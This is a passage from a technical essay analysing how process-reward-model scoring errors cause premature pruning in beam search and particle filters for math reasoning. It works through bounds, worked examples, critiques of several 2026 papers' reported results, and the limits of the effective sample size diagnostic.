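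The chance of returning a correct answer is therefore the product of three probabilities: that the model writes a viable path, that at least one viable path then survives pruning, and that the final choice is then correct. For best-of-8, which prunes nothing, the product is 0.798 × 1 × 0.911. A search that prunes uses the saved compute to generate more candidates, which raises the chance that at least one is viable. It beats a search without pruning only if this gain exceeds the loss from discarding viable paths.

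These causes are easy to confuse in a long search. If a beam drops its only good path at step 2, the record of step 5 may show a shortage of good candidates, even though the cause lies at step 2. An investigator therefore has to find the earliest step at which the viable paths disappeared.

Dropping a hopeless path is correct, but judging by step labels can make it look like a mistake, as with the attempt to list the coverings, where every step is right. The bound that Cheshmi and colleagues proved has a similar problem, because it protects the path that the PRM itself later scores highest.

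### The luckiest error wins

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, work out how noisy scores produce premature pruning. They write each score as the true value plus a fixed bias and random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and is independent across candidates. They start with greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step.

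A high score can come from a high value or from a lucky error, so the top scorer among many candidates tends to have a lucky error. The largest of seven independent errors is 1.35σ on average, while the error of a candidate chosen in advance is zero on average. If one viable candidate competes with seven non-viable ones, its true value must therefore exceed theirs by about 1.35σ for its score to match their highest score on average.

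Their Theorem 1 turns this into a lower bound. Suppose there are V viable and W non-viable candidates. For any number a, the chance that greedy search keeps a non-viable one is at least

Φ(a)^V × [1 − Φ(a + g)^W],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and g is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise, measured in units of σ.

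The proof uses a threshold that is a units of noise above the best noise-free score of any viable candidate. Φ(a)^V is the chance that the noise of every viable candidate is below a, which keeps all their scores below the threshold. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has noise above a + g, which is enough to put its score above the threshold. When both happen, the top scorer is non-viable. The bound holds for any a, so one can choose the a that makes it largest.

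With one viable candidate, seven non-viable ones and a lead of one unit of noise, the bound is largest when a is very close to 0. Setting a = 0 gives Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1)⁷ = 0.841⁷ = 0.298, so the bound is 0.5 × (1 − 0.298) = 0.35. The true risk is higher because greedy search can also fail in ways that are not included in the bound. If the seven non-viable candidates all have the same noise-free score, the risk calculated directly is 0.61.

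| Lead of the viable candidate (units of noise) | Lower bound on losing it, greedy search | Actual chance of losing it, greedy search | Actual chance of losing it, beam of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

The last column shows the effect of a wider beam. A beam of four loses the viable candidate only if at least four of the seven others outscore it. Joo and Klabjan extend their bound to beams in the same way and conclude that a wider beam reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

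The bound becomes weak when the non-viable candidates differ from one another, because g is the lead over the worst of them. Adding one absurd candidate makes g large and the bound nearly zero, although the other seven are still as likely to outscore the good path.

### When more candidates help and when they hurt

Suppose the search samples sixteen candidates instead of eight, with the same lead of one unit of noise. If all eight extra candidates are non-viable, the chance of losing the one viable candidate rises from 0.61 to 0.74. If one of the eight is viable, the chance that greedy search keeps a non-viable candidate falls to 0.56. Joo and Klabjan's Theorem 2 averages over the number of viable candidates. It adds together the chance that the model writes no viable candidate and the chance that a non-viable one wins by luck. The first of these is (1 − p)^N if each of N samples is viable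 with probability p. Joo and Klabjan conclude that a larger N may not fix the problem when p is small, since it also gives non-viable candidates more chances to win.

Their own assumptions imply that sampling more candidates can, on average, only raise the chance that the top scorer is viable, at least if all viable candidates have one noise-free score and all non-viable ones a lower one. This is because more samples raise the top score, and when every candidate has normally distributed noise of the same size, a higher score always makes viability more likely. For extra samples to hurt on average, the largest errors must fall mainly on the bad candidates.

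Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, show a beam search step on a competition problem where the process reward model (PRM) gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. They then scored both steps repeatedly while switching off random parts of the PRM, to see how firmly its training had fixed each score. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one. This is only one example, and the variance is only an indirect sign of how large the scoring error is.

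The table compares the two situations when each candidate is viable with probability 0.125. In the middle column, all candidates have the same noise and viable ones score one unit higher on average. In the last column, viable candidates always score 0.76, while non-viable ones score 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.18, roughly the spread that Song and colleagues found for the wrong step.

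| Candidates sampled | Greedy search keeps a viable one, equal noise | Greedy search keeps a viable one, more noise on bad candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With unequal noise, sampling more candidates helps up to about four and then does harm, because some bad candidate almost always scores above 0.76. Cinquin and colleagues' greedy search did slightly worse with 20 candidates per step than with 6, which fits the last column better than the middle one.

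### Losses over many steps

Pruning happens at every step, and Joo and Klabjan treat the loss of the last viable path as permanent, so the probabilities of keeping a viable path at each step multiply. If the probability of losing the last one is 0.05 at each step, the probability of still having one after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the probability of loss is 0.01 at each step, it is about 0.82.

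Song and colleagues instead assume that a wrong choice lowers the final chance of success by at least Δ but does not necessarily rule it out. If a step includes an unfamiliar candidate with probability ε, and the PRM then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, the expected loss in the chance of success after T steps is at least T · ε · ρ · Δ. With 20 steps, ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.1, the loss is at least 0.1. This formula cannot hold for very long solutions, because the predicted loss eventually exceeds 1. For moderate lengths it is probably the more realistic of the two, because models sometimes recover from a wrong choice.

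Song and colleagues also prove that the loss grows more slowly if the search averages more and more scores from randomly altered copies of the PRM and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus in their theorem is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it cannot change the ranking, and the improvement comes entirely from the averaging. The theorem assumes that the average is unbiased, so it does not cover bias shared by the copies, which averaging cannot remove.

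### How well the assumptions hold

Joo and Klabjan call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer, the loose definition that nearly every beginning meets. Their Theorem 1 does not depend on that definition, because its proof works for any division of the candidates into two groups, such as those with values above 0.2 and those below. The argument about depth is weaker when the groups are divided by value, because paths with low values sometimes recover. A search that has kept only such paths is less likely to succeed but still can, so the multiplied figures overstate the damage.

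The assumption of independent noise is doubtful for text, because a PRM will usually make similar errors on partial solutions that share an approach or differ only in wording. Shared errors make greedy search safer and wide beams less useful. Suppose the seven non-viable candidates in the example above all have exactly the same error. They then count as one competitor, and greedy search loses the viable candidate with probability 0.24 instead of 0.61. But when one of them outscores the viable candidate, all seven do, so a beam of four also loses it with probability 0.24, compared with 0.18 under independent noise.

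Scoring errors also persist from one step to the next, whereas the depth calculation assumes a new error at each step. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that independent noise does not cover errors shared by similar paths, and they treat those separately.

Joo and Klabjan also assume that bias and noise both shrink, or at least do not grow, as the solution gets longer. They cite Cinquin and colleagues, who report correlations that rise towards the end of a solution. This supports the assumption only weakly, because the correlations would rise even for a perfect scorer. Cinquin and colleagues write in their abstract that PRM reliability "degrades with reasoning depth", which sounds like the opposite, but they base that phrase on the same correlations.

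Joo and Klabjan write in their abstract that non-viable paths become more likely to get spuriously high scores as depth increases. But under their own assumption, if the lead and the mix of candidates stay the same, that risk falls at each step and only the accumulated risk grows. If the chance of losing the last viable path is 30 percent at the first step and halves at every step after that, the search ends with a viable path about 51 percent of the time, and nearly all the losses occur in the first four steps. A remedy would then help most at the beginning of a solution.

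### Keeping paths that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, which they call maximin search, targets the errors that similar paths share. Ordinary beam search keeps the m paths with the highest total score. Maximin search keeps the m paths with the highest value of

(total score) − B × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs of kept paths).

The sum counts each pair of paths in both orders and includes each path's similarity to itself, which is 1. The square root of the sum is 2 for four completely different paths and 4 for four identical ones. The larger B is, the less the search relies on the scores, and B = 0 gives ordinary beam search.

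Suppose a search can keep two of three paths. The first two score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.9. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. With B = 0.3, the first two paths together get 1.78 − 0.3 × √3.8, or 1.20, while the first and third get 1.70 − 0.3 × √2.2, or 1.26, so the search keeps the first and third. With B = 0.1, it would keep the first two.

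The square root comes from a theorem. If the PRM's error changes gradually between similar paths, and B limits both the size of the error and how abruptly it changes, then the largest possible error in a set's total score is exactly B times that square root. The formula therefore gives the lowest true total consistent with the scores, and the search picks the set for which this total is highest. To measure similarity, the program compares the PRM's internal representations of the two texts. It re-estimates B at each step and, when no true step values are available, bases the estimate on how much the PRM's scores vary along each path. That variation is an imperfect measure of error because a PRM can be consistently wrong.

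Joo and Klabjan also prove a condition under which the penalty stops a beam of non-viable paths from being the best choice. Suppose a beam holds four non-viable paths. The other three are each at least 0.9 similar to the weakest, and the best viable path is at most 0.3 similar to those three. With B = 0.3, this beam is no longer the best choice if the viable path scores less than 0.3 × ¾ × 0.6, or 0.135, below the weakest path. The theorem does not guarantee that the viable path is selected, because a different set of non-viable paths might score even higher.

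The penalty also depends on the PRM representing good and bad paths differently. It should protect an unusual substitution against six standard expansions. It would do little for the domino problem, where the solutions with T(2) = 2 and T(2) = 3 differ by a single digit. Maximin search might treat them as near duplicates and keep only the higher-scoring one.

The experiments used two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and one PRM, Skywork o1-PRM-1.5B, without further training. The four problem sets were GSM8K, MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each model was tested on each set with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel paths, for a total of 16 settings. Both beam searches kept a quarter of the paths at each step and sampled four continuations of each. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over both models and both budgets.

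| Problem set | Best-of-N | Ordinary PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| MATH500 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 72.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improved on ordinary PRM beam search by an average of 17 to 35 percent relative to the baseline and did best in 14 of the 16 settings. Their results table does not support that range. The average relative gains for the four combinations of model and budget are 28, 3, 26 and 9 percent, or about 17 percent overall. Most of that comes from AIME, where the baseline is so low that a few extra solutions produce a large relative gain. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, which they ran three times, so the biggest jump, from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, is seven more correct answers in 90 attempts. The average relative gain on GSM8K and MATH500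 is about 2.5 percent. Across all 16 settings, accuracy rises by about two percentage points on average.

The text and the table also disagree in one place, on Phi's accuracy on AIME 2024 with 64 paths. The text reports a rise from 6.7 to 13.3 percent, but the table gives 7.8 and 8.9. Four of the 14 best results are ties, and plain best-of-N is one of the tied methods in all four.

Maximin search improved modestly on ordinary PRM beam search and added less than one percent to the running time. It did worse in only one of the 16 settings, by 0.2 points. It also matched or beat best-of-N in all 16, which ordinary PRM beam search did not.

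When independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 was added to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH500 problems, ordinary beam search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4 percent. This suggests that variety among the paths protects against random errors too, but it does not test the theory behind the penalty, which concerns errors that similar paths share.

### The case for pruning early

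Early pruning loses little if solutions that start badly almost never recover. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* that early errors often lead to irreversible failure, and that the failed solutions waste compute and distort the majority vote.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how starting from the beginning of a wrong solution affects a reasoning model's accuracy. For each of several models, the experiment took ten wrong solutions to ten AIME problems that the model sometimes solved, kept the first 15 percent of each solution, and had the model finish it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than without the fixed beginning. That is a large loss from a short beginning, but these models succeed on between 51 and 80 percent of single attempts on the whole contest, so many of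 the beginnings could evidently still lead to a correct answer. Some may have contained no mistake, since the experiment chose them only because the solution ended wrongly.

Recovery seems to get harder as more wrong text accumulates. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a model is given the first 75 percent of a flawed solution and rewrites the rest, it typically continues along a similar wrong line. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models that had committed to an early mistake, such as a false assumption in a geometry problem, tended to generate later steps that supported it. Cutting the text back to before the mistake helped more than letting the model continue.

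Pruning later also uses more compute. Bi and colleagues generated 64 solutions per problem, and on AIME 2024 the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 12,200 tokens for each. Their method pauses all 64 after 2,048 tokens and finishes only the best 8, which cut the total from 782,000 tokens to 204,000, a 74 percent reduction. Pausing halfway through each solution would have saved only about 44 percent.

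The method, called STOP, appends a few specially trained tokens to an unfinished solution, and a small add-on to the language model converts the model's internal state at that point into a probability of success. To create training labels, the researchers had the model continue each unfinished solution 32 times and recorded the fraction of correct answers, which directly estimates that probability. They left out problems that the model solved more than 28 or fewer than 4 times out of 32, because there was little to learn from those.

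Random pruning would on average leave the accuracy of the remaining solutions unchanged, so Bi and colleagues compare the average accuracy of the 8 kept solutions with that of all 64. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 30.1 to 37.9 percent. It also rose by two to fifteen points for every other model and problem set they tried. Pruning at the same point with a separate PRM raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 32.5 percent, and to 37.5 percent after they retrained the PRM on the STOP labels. Most of STOP's advantage over the original PRM on that test therefore came from the labels. On the other tests, the retrained PRM usually stayed one to six points behind STOP.

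These averages don't show how much premature pruning occurred. On average, about 19 of the 64 solutions (30.1 percent) were correct, as were about 3 of the 8 kept (37.9 percent). The method therefore discarded about 16 solutions per problem that would have been correct, while keeping about five wrong ones. This does no harm on a problem with dozens of correct solutions. But if only one solution in 64 is correct, the method fails when it discards that one, and an average over all problems is a poor measure of how often this happens.

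The same 204,000 tokens would have been enough for about 17 complete solutions without pruning. On average about 5 of those would be correct, compared with 3 of the 8 left after pruning, but that is a lower share, 30 percent instead of 38. The higher share after pruning helps a majority vote, but a reliable checker would do better with the larger number of correct solutions. Bi and colleagues tested voting at equal compute and report that pruning raised the AIME 2025 accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, from 84 to nearly 90 percent.

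They also fitted a formula for how many paths to keep. For solutions of about 8,650 tokens and a budget of 158,000 tokens, it gives a keep rate of roughly one path in ten after the first 2,048 tokens. For solutions of about 12,000 tokens and a budget of 275,000, with a pause after 3,000, the rate is nearly one in three. Keeping more paths makes sense when solutions are longer, since a fixed number of tokens reveals less about a longer solution. But they fitted the formula with one model on two problem sets, so the strong dependence on solution length is inferred from two lengths.

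### Measuring pruning errors

The direct way to check whether a pruning decision was premature is to have the model finish the dropped paths. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a suitable design to study how well models recover from misleading beginnings. It takes 131 MATH500 problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed, cuts one wrong solution per problem at every tenth of its length from 10 to 90 percent, and generates 32 continuations from each cut. The success rate at each cut estimates the value at that point. Applying the same procedure to both the kept and the dropped paths of a search would estimate the size of each pruning error.

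A survival rate alone can be misleading. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs all its layers four times for each token. Kirin split the computation into branches by slightly disturbing the model's internal state. At several points in each pass, a small classifier scored each branch from its internal state, and at most eight branches continued. On nine tasks not used to train the classifier, the branch with the best final answer survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions.

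That is 97 percent, but the disturbances rarely changed the outcome. Across the 48 tasks, 92.8 percent of new branches ended with the same result as the branch they came from. In 35 tasks every branch had the same result, so no pruning rule could have changed it. Kirin concludes that only about five tasks could distinguish the classifier from random pruning.

If 4 of 16 branches are equally good and the search keeps 8 at random, at least one of the four survives 96 percent of the time. A test of a pruning rule should therefore compare it with random pruning that keeps the same number of paths, on decisions where the candidates differ in value.

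Kirin's later experiment tested pruning on 180 difficult logic questions, with six sampled answers to each. The classifier scored the answers after 80 tokens and kept two, then returned the one it preferred after reading both in full. It was right on 45.6 percent of the questions, while 95 percent of random prunings scored 43.9 percent or lower, so the early scores carried some information. Finishing three answers and letting the same classifier choose (best-of-3) gave 40.6 percent, and finishing four gave 42.2 percent. Pruning's leads of 5.0 and 3.3 points have 95 percent intervals that include zero (−2.2 to 12.2 and −3.9 to 10.0), so the experiment does not show whether pruning beats best-of-N. By one count, pruning generated slightly more text than best-of-3, at 868 tokens per question against 814.

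At least one of the six answers was correct on 83.3 percent of the questions, but pruning and the final choice together lost 37.7 of those percentage points. Dividing that loss between them would require counting the questions on which at least one of the two surviving answers was correct.

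## Weight degeneracy and the effective sample size

Finishing the dropped paths shows what a search has lost, but it takes about as much compute as not pruning at all. Most people who run particle filters instead monitor the effective sample size, which takes less compute because it needs only the weights. It measures weight degeneracy, the state in which a few paths hold nearly all the weight. A filter in that state still stores and extends N paths, but its next resampling will copy one or two of them and drop most of the rest.

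### The effective number of paths

Divide each path's weight by the total, so that the normalized weights W₁ to W_N add up to 1. The effective sample size (ESS) is

ESS = 1 / (W₁² + W₂² + … + W_N²).

The ESS is N when all N paths have the same weight, 2 when two paths split all the weight equally, and 1 when one path has all of it. In the eight-path example, accurate scores of 0.5 for each of the two A paths and 0.1 for each of the six B paths give normalized weights of 0.3125 and 0.0625, and an ESS of 4.6.

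The effective sample size also equals N / (1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For a given N, it therefore depends only on the spread of the weights relative to their mean. The accurate scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.173, so CV² is 0.75 and the effective sample size is 8/1.75, which is again 4.6.

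*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the effective sample size (ESS) to a 1992 technical report by Kong. He wanted to know how many draws from the target distribution would estimate an average as precisely as N weighted draws from another distribution. With an ESS of 4.6, the eight weighted paths should therefore estimate an average about as precisely as four or five paths drawn directly from the target.

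The ESS also indicates how precisely the filter estimates Z, the model's overall chance of solving the problem. The relative error of the estimate is about √(1/ESS − 1/N), according to a formula in Carmier, Kyrgyzov and Cournède (2018), *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter*. With the accurate scores, the eight paths give an estimate of 0.2 with a relative error of 31 percent. With an ESS of 1, the relative error would be 94 percent.

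As the number of paths N grows, ESS/N approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is one plus the chi-square divergence of the target distribution from the model's output distribution (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*). Equivalently, ρ is the average, over the model's outputs, of the squared ratio of a solution's target probability to its probability under the model. If the model solves a problem with probability m and the reward is 0 or 1, the ratio is 1/m for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so ρ is m × 1/m², or 1/m. A model that succeeds once in 240 attempts has a ρ of 240.

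Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that averages of any bounded quantity are accurate when N is well above ρ, and that some averages are badly wrong with high probability when N is well below ρ. With eight complete solutions and a ρ of 240, there is a 97 percent chance that no solution is correct. The sample estimate of ρ equals N/ESS, which cannot exceed N because the ESS is at least 1. So an estimate much larger than N, which they describe as a sign that N is too small, cannot occur. With eight paths, a true ρ of 10 and a true ρ of 10,000 can give the same estimate.

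### How the weights drift apart

If a filter never resamples, it multiplies each path's weight by a new factor at every step. Carmier and colleagues note that in a tracking filter, this factor is the probability of the new measurement. Precise measurements make the weights unequal at once and imprecise ones do so eventually, so after enough measurements a few particles carry most of the weight almost regardless of the noise.

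Logarithms show how fast this happens. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so if the factors at different steps are independent and the log of each has variance s², the log of the weight after t steps has variance ts². A sum of many independent terms roughly follows a bell curve, which makes the weights log-normal. For a log-normal weight w, the average of w² divided by the square of the average of w is exp(ts²). That ratio is 1 + CV², so

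ESS/N ≈ exp(−ts²).

If s = 0.5, a typical factor is about 1.65 times larger or smaller than the median. This value is moderate. It lies between the standard deviations of the log scores in the eight-path example, which are 0.30 when the scores are misleading and 0.70 when they are accurate. After 20 steps, ts² is 5 and the ESS has fallen to 0.7 percent of N.

| Steps | ESS/N in a very large set | ESS of a typical set of eight | Weight held by the top path |
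|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 6.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 4.2 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.007 | 2.1 | 66% |

The last two columns place the eight log-weights at the average positions of eight sorted draws from a bell curve. Their values differ from the formula's, which gives an impossible ESS of 0.05 for eight paths after 20 steps, because the formula includes extremely rare paths with enormous weights. At 20 steps, the weights that contribute most to the average of w² belong to about one path in 250,000. A small set almost never contains such a path, so its ESS looks much better than the formula predicts.

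The independence assumption is optimistic for a PRM because its errors tend to persist from step to step. The spread of the log weights then grows in proportion to t instead of √t. For example, if a PRM gives one path 0.4 and another 0.8 at each of 20 steps, and the program multiplies the scores together, the second path ends up with 2²⁰ (more than a million) times the weight of the first.

### Dividing by the old score or multiplying scores together

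That million-to-one gap arises when a program multiplies a path's weight by the new score at every step, as some do. If the program first divides each new score by the old one, as in the filter that Golowich and colleagues analyse, the intermediate scores cancel and the weights of the two paths above stay at two to one, however long the paths become.

Multiplying the scores along a path is correct if each score covers only the new step, for example as the probability that this step is right given that the earlier ones were. If each score already covers the whole unfinished solution, the product is a wrong estimate of the path's value because it counts the early steps repeatedly.

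The table shows route A's share of the total weight in the eight-path example, without resampling. Each score applies to a whole unfinished solution, and the true values stay at 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so the correct share is always 0.625.

| Scores so far | Ratio rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Misleading, then misleading | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| Misleading, then accurate | 0.625 | 0.455 |
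| Misleading, then accurate twice | 0.625 | 0.806 |
| Accurate three times | 0.625 | 0.977 |
| Accurate, then misleading | 0.143 | 0.455 |

Under the ratio rule, one accurate score fully corrects the earlier error, as long as some A paths are left. The product rule corrects only part of it at first and then overcorrects. The fifth row matters most for premature pruning because it shows that even with a perfect scorer, the product rule cuts route B to 2.3 percent of the weight, when it should have 37.5 percent.

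The ratio rule depends entirely on the latest score, as the last row shows. It discards accurate early scores along with misleading ones, while a product lets independent errors partly average out. Late scores are usually based on more information, which favours the ratio rule, but a program whose later scores were worse than its early ones would do better with the product.

Several language-model systems use ratios as weights. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) weight each path by the ratio of its new score to its old one when the next step comes from the unmodified model. Zhao and colleagues use the ratio of successive targets, with a correction when tokens are drawn from some other distribution. They also prove that the weights at one step vary least when each token is drawn in proportion to its probability under the model times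 the score of the text that includes it. That is feasible when a small network can score every possible next token, but a PRM that scores whole steps would have to rate every possible next step.

Feng and colleagues draw steps from the ordinary model for this reason, and they weight each path by the square root of the ratio, √(new value / old value). They derive the root by working backwards from the last step to find the intermediate proportions that make the next set of weights vary least. Low-value paths get more places than they would in proportion to their value, because a success from such a path later receives a large weight, and a filter that kept very few of them would give erratic results. With accurate values in the eight-path example, route A's share would be 0.43 instead of 0.625. Using the root does not bias the final estimates, provided the last step uses the true reward.

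Puri and colleagues use the product rule. Their text defines the new weight as the old weight times the new score. Their algorithm resamples at every step by the exponential rule and never divides by the previous score. Since earlier resampling has already shaped the set according to the earlier scores, each step in effect multiplies in another exponential. This would suit a PRM that rated single steps, in line with their assumption that every step must pass. But their best test results came from having the PRM give one score to the whole unfinished solution, which means the early steps are counted repeatedly.

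The exponential reduces the effect of repeated counting. For the two paths with scores of 0.4 and 0.8, twenty rounds produce a gap of e⁸, or about 3,000 to one, instead of a million to one. If an accurate score follows a misleading one in the eight-path example, route A's share returns to its starting value of exactly 0.25. With a budget of 64 solutions on MATH500, the filter brought Llama-3.2-1B to 59.6 percent, against 47.8 for a weighted form of best-of-N and 52.8 for a variant of beam search that runs separate subtrees. So repeated counting did not ruin the method, though Puri and colleagues did not compare it with ratio weights. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same filter and also multiplies the old weight by the new likelihood.

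*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) can validly multiply factors to get a path's weight, because each factor concerns a new token. It has no reward model, and its target is the model's own probability for a whole solution raised to a power α, which favours solutions the model finds likely. Even when each token is drawn in the way that makes the weights most stable, the log of a path's weight is −(α − 1) times the sum of its Rényi entropies, which measure how undecided the model was before each token. With α = 4, as in the paper's experiments, two paths whose entropies differ by an average of 0.01 per token are 15 apart in log-weight after 500 tokens, a factor of about three million.

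### Exponential numbers of paths

This problem is extreme in numerical weather prediction, where the hidden state of the atmosphere can have more than a million components. Motivated by this application, *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) analyzes a single round of weighting in which each of d components of the state contributes its own evidence. The log of the weight is then a sum of d terms and is approximately normal, with variance proportional to d, so d has the same role as the number of steps above.

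In their simulations with bell-curve noise, the largest weight moved towards 1 as d rose from 10 to 50 to 100, even though the number of particles rose from 316 to 17,676 to 100,000. They proved that the largest weight tends to 1 unless the number of particles grows at least exponentially in the cube root of d, and they argue that with bell-curve noise the number must grow exponentially in d itself. Heavier-tailed noise slowed the collapse in simulations but didn't prevent it. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) expresses the requirement in terms of an effective dimension, since many components of a real system may carry little independent information.

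Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a sharper count, showing that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient when the log weights cluster around their mean. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log of (target probability / model probability) over draws from the target. For log-normal weights D is ts²/2, so 20 steps with s = 0.5 need about 12 paths, whereas the chi-square figure is exp(5), or 148. The estimate of 12 is only good to an order of magnitude, because the log weights have a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is a factor of nine in the weights. With 100 such steps, the estimate rises to about 270,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a version for rare events, for which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

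The weighting rule determines whether these numbers apply to a reasoning search. Under the product rule, the number of steps acts as the dimension, so the weights collapse on long solutions. Under the ratio rule, the weight at any step before the last depends only on the latest score. If all scores lie between a and b, the ESS without resampling is at least 4ab/(a + b)² times N. For scores between 0.05 and 0.95, this bound is 19 percent of N, regardless of the number of steps.

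The exponential sample requirement returns at the end, when the true reward replaces the score. Wrong solutions then get zero weight, so a search without resampling needs about 1/m paths, and here the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler figures agree exactly. If every step must be right and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, then 1/m is 87 for a 20-step problem and about 7,500 for a 40-step problem. Feng and colleagues show that an existing method, voting among finished solutions weighted by a verifier's scores, is also importance sampling. A filter resamples along the way to avoid having to meet the requirement all at once, and whether it succeeds depends on the accuracy of the scores. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) mentions the two general ways to meet such a requirement, using more samples or shrinking the divergence by tempering.

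### When a high ESS is bad news

In the eight-path example, the worst outcomes occur when the ESS is close to N, even though such a value seems healthy. The table uses the ratio rule and resampling after the first score.

| Situation | ESS out of 8 | Route A's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| First scores misleading | 7.5 | 14% |
| First scores accurate | 4.6 | 62.5% |
| Second scores accurate, no A path survived | 8.0 | 0% |
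| Second scores accurate, one A path survived | 2.7 | 59% |

In the misleading case, the scorer favours the wrong route, yet the ESS is near its maximum. Both sets of first scores have a standard deviation of 0.173, but the mean is 0.2 for the accurate scores and 0.7 for the misleading ones. Under proportional weights, the ESS depends on the spread relative to the mean, so the higher mean raises it. A PRM that overrates everything, as Park and colleagues found with weak models, therefore produces a high ESS even when it favours the wrong route.

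The ESS is even more misleading in the last two rows. It is at its maximum in the runs that have already lost route A, but drops to 2.7 where a single A path survives and regains most of the weight. Someone who treated a low ESS as a fault might intervene just as the filter was recovering from an error.

Elvira and colleagues explain that the ESS depends only on the weights, not on the paths that carry them. After any resampling the weights are equal, so the ESS equals N even if the set consists of N copies of one path, which could have no chance of success.

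Their second objection is that the usual formula ignores which average one wants to estimate, although Kong's original definition depends on it. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the sampling distribution and the target are the same bell curve, so all weights are equal and the ESS is N. If the task is to estimate the probability of landing far out in the tails, the relative error still grows without limit as the tail gets rarer. A search on a hard problem is much like this, because it has to find one correct solution among many wrong ones.

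The derivation of the formula also neglects bias, which can be large for small N, drops a remainder term that nobody has shown to be small, and assumes that all samples are independent draws from one distribution. Paths in a filter that resamples share ancestors, so they are not independent. In a test with 4, 16 and 256 samples, Elvira and colleagues shifted the sampling distribution away from the target. The formula overstated the true effective size every time, and the overstatement grew with the mismatch.

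The formula can also underestimate the effective sample size. When Elvira and colleagues made the sampling distribution wider than the target, 16 or 256 weighted samples sometimes estimated the mean better than the same number of draws from the target. The true effective size then exceeded N, the largest value the formula can give. A low ESS therefore does not always prove that the estimate is poor.

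One proposed modification multiplies each weight by the size of the quantity of interest before computing the ESS. For a reasoning search, that quantity could be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If eight finished paths have equal weight and three are correct, the modified ESS is 3. This is a much better measure of success, but it requires knowing which answers are correct. It can therefore be used in a benchmark study but not to guide a live search.

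Chatterjee and Diaconis reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that a common stopping test, based on the variance estimated from the samples, will probably be met by a number of samples that does not depend on the problem. That number can be as large as about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so they also give a practical example. Each sample is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the distribution of that number for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated error stayed small throughout a run of up to a million samples, though it did not match the actual error. They have not proved that normalized diagnostics like the ESS fail in the same way, but they suspect that any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate will have similar problems.

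They suggest averaging the share of the largest weight over repeated runs and requiring it to fall below a threshold such as 0.01. That would take at least 100 paths, more than most reasoning searches use, and they acknowledge that the test can pass when the sample has missed an important part of the target. If there are 1,000 equally likely first steps and one of them accounts for about half of the target, eight samples will miss it 99 percent of the time. All eight weights are then equal, so the largest share is at its minimum and the ESS is 8, even though about half of the target is missing. An unusual substitution that the model rarely writes is a first step of this kind.

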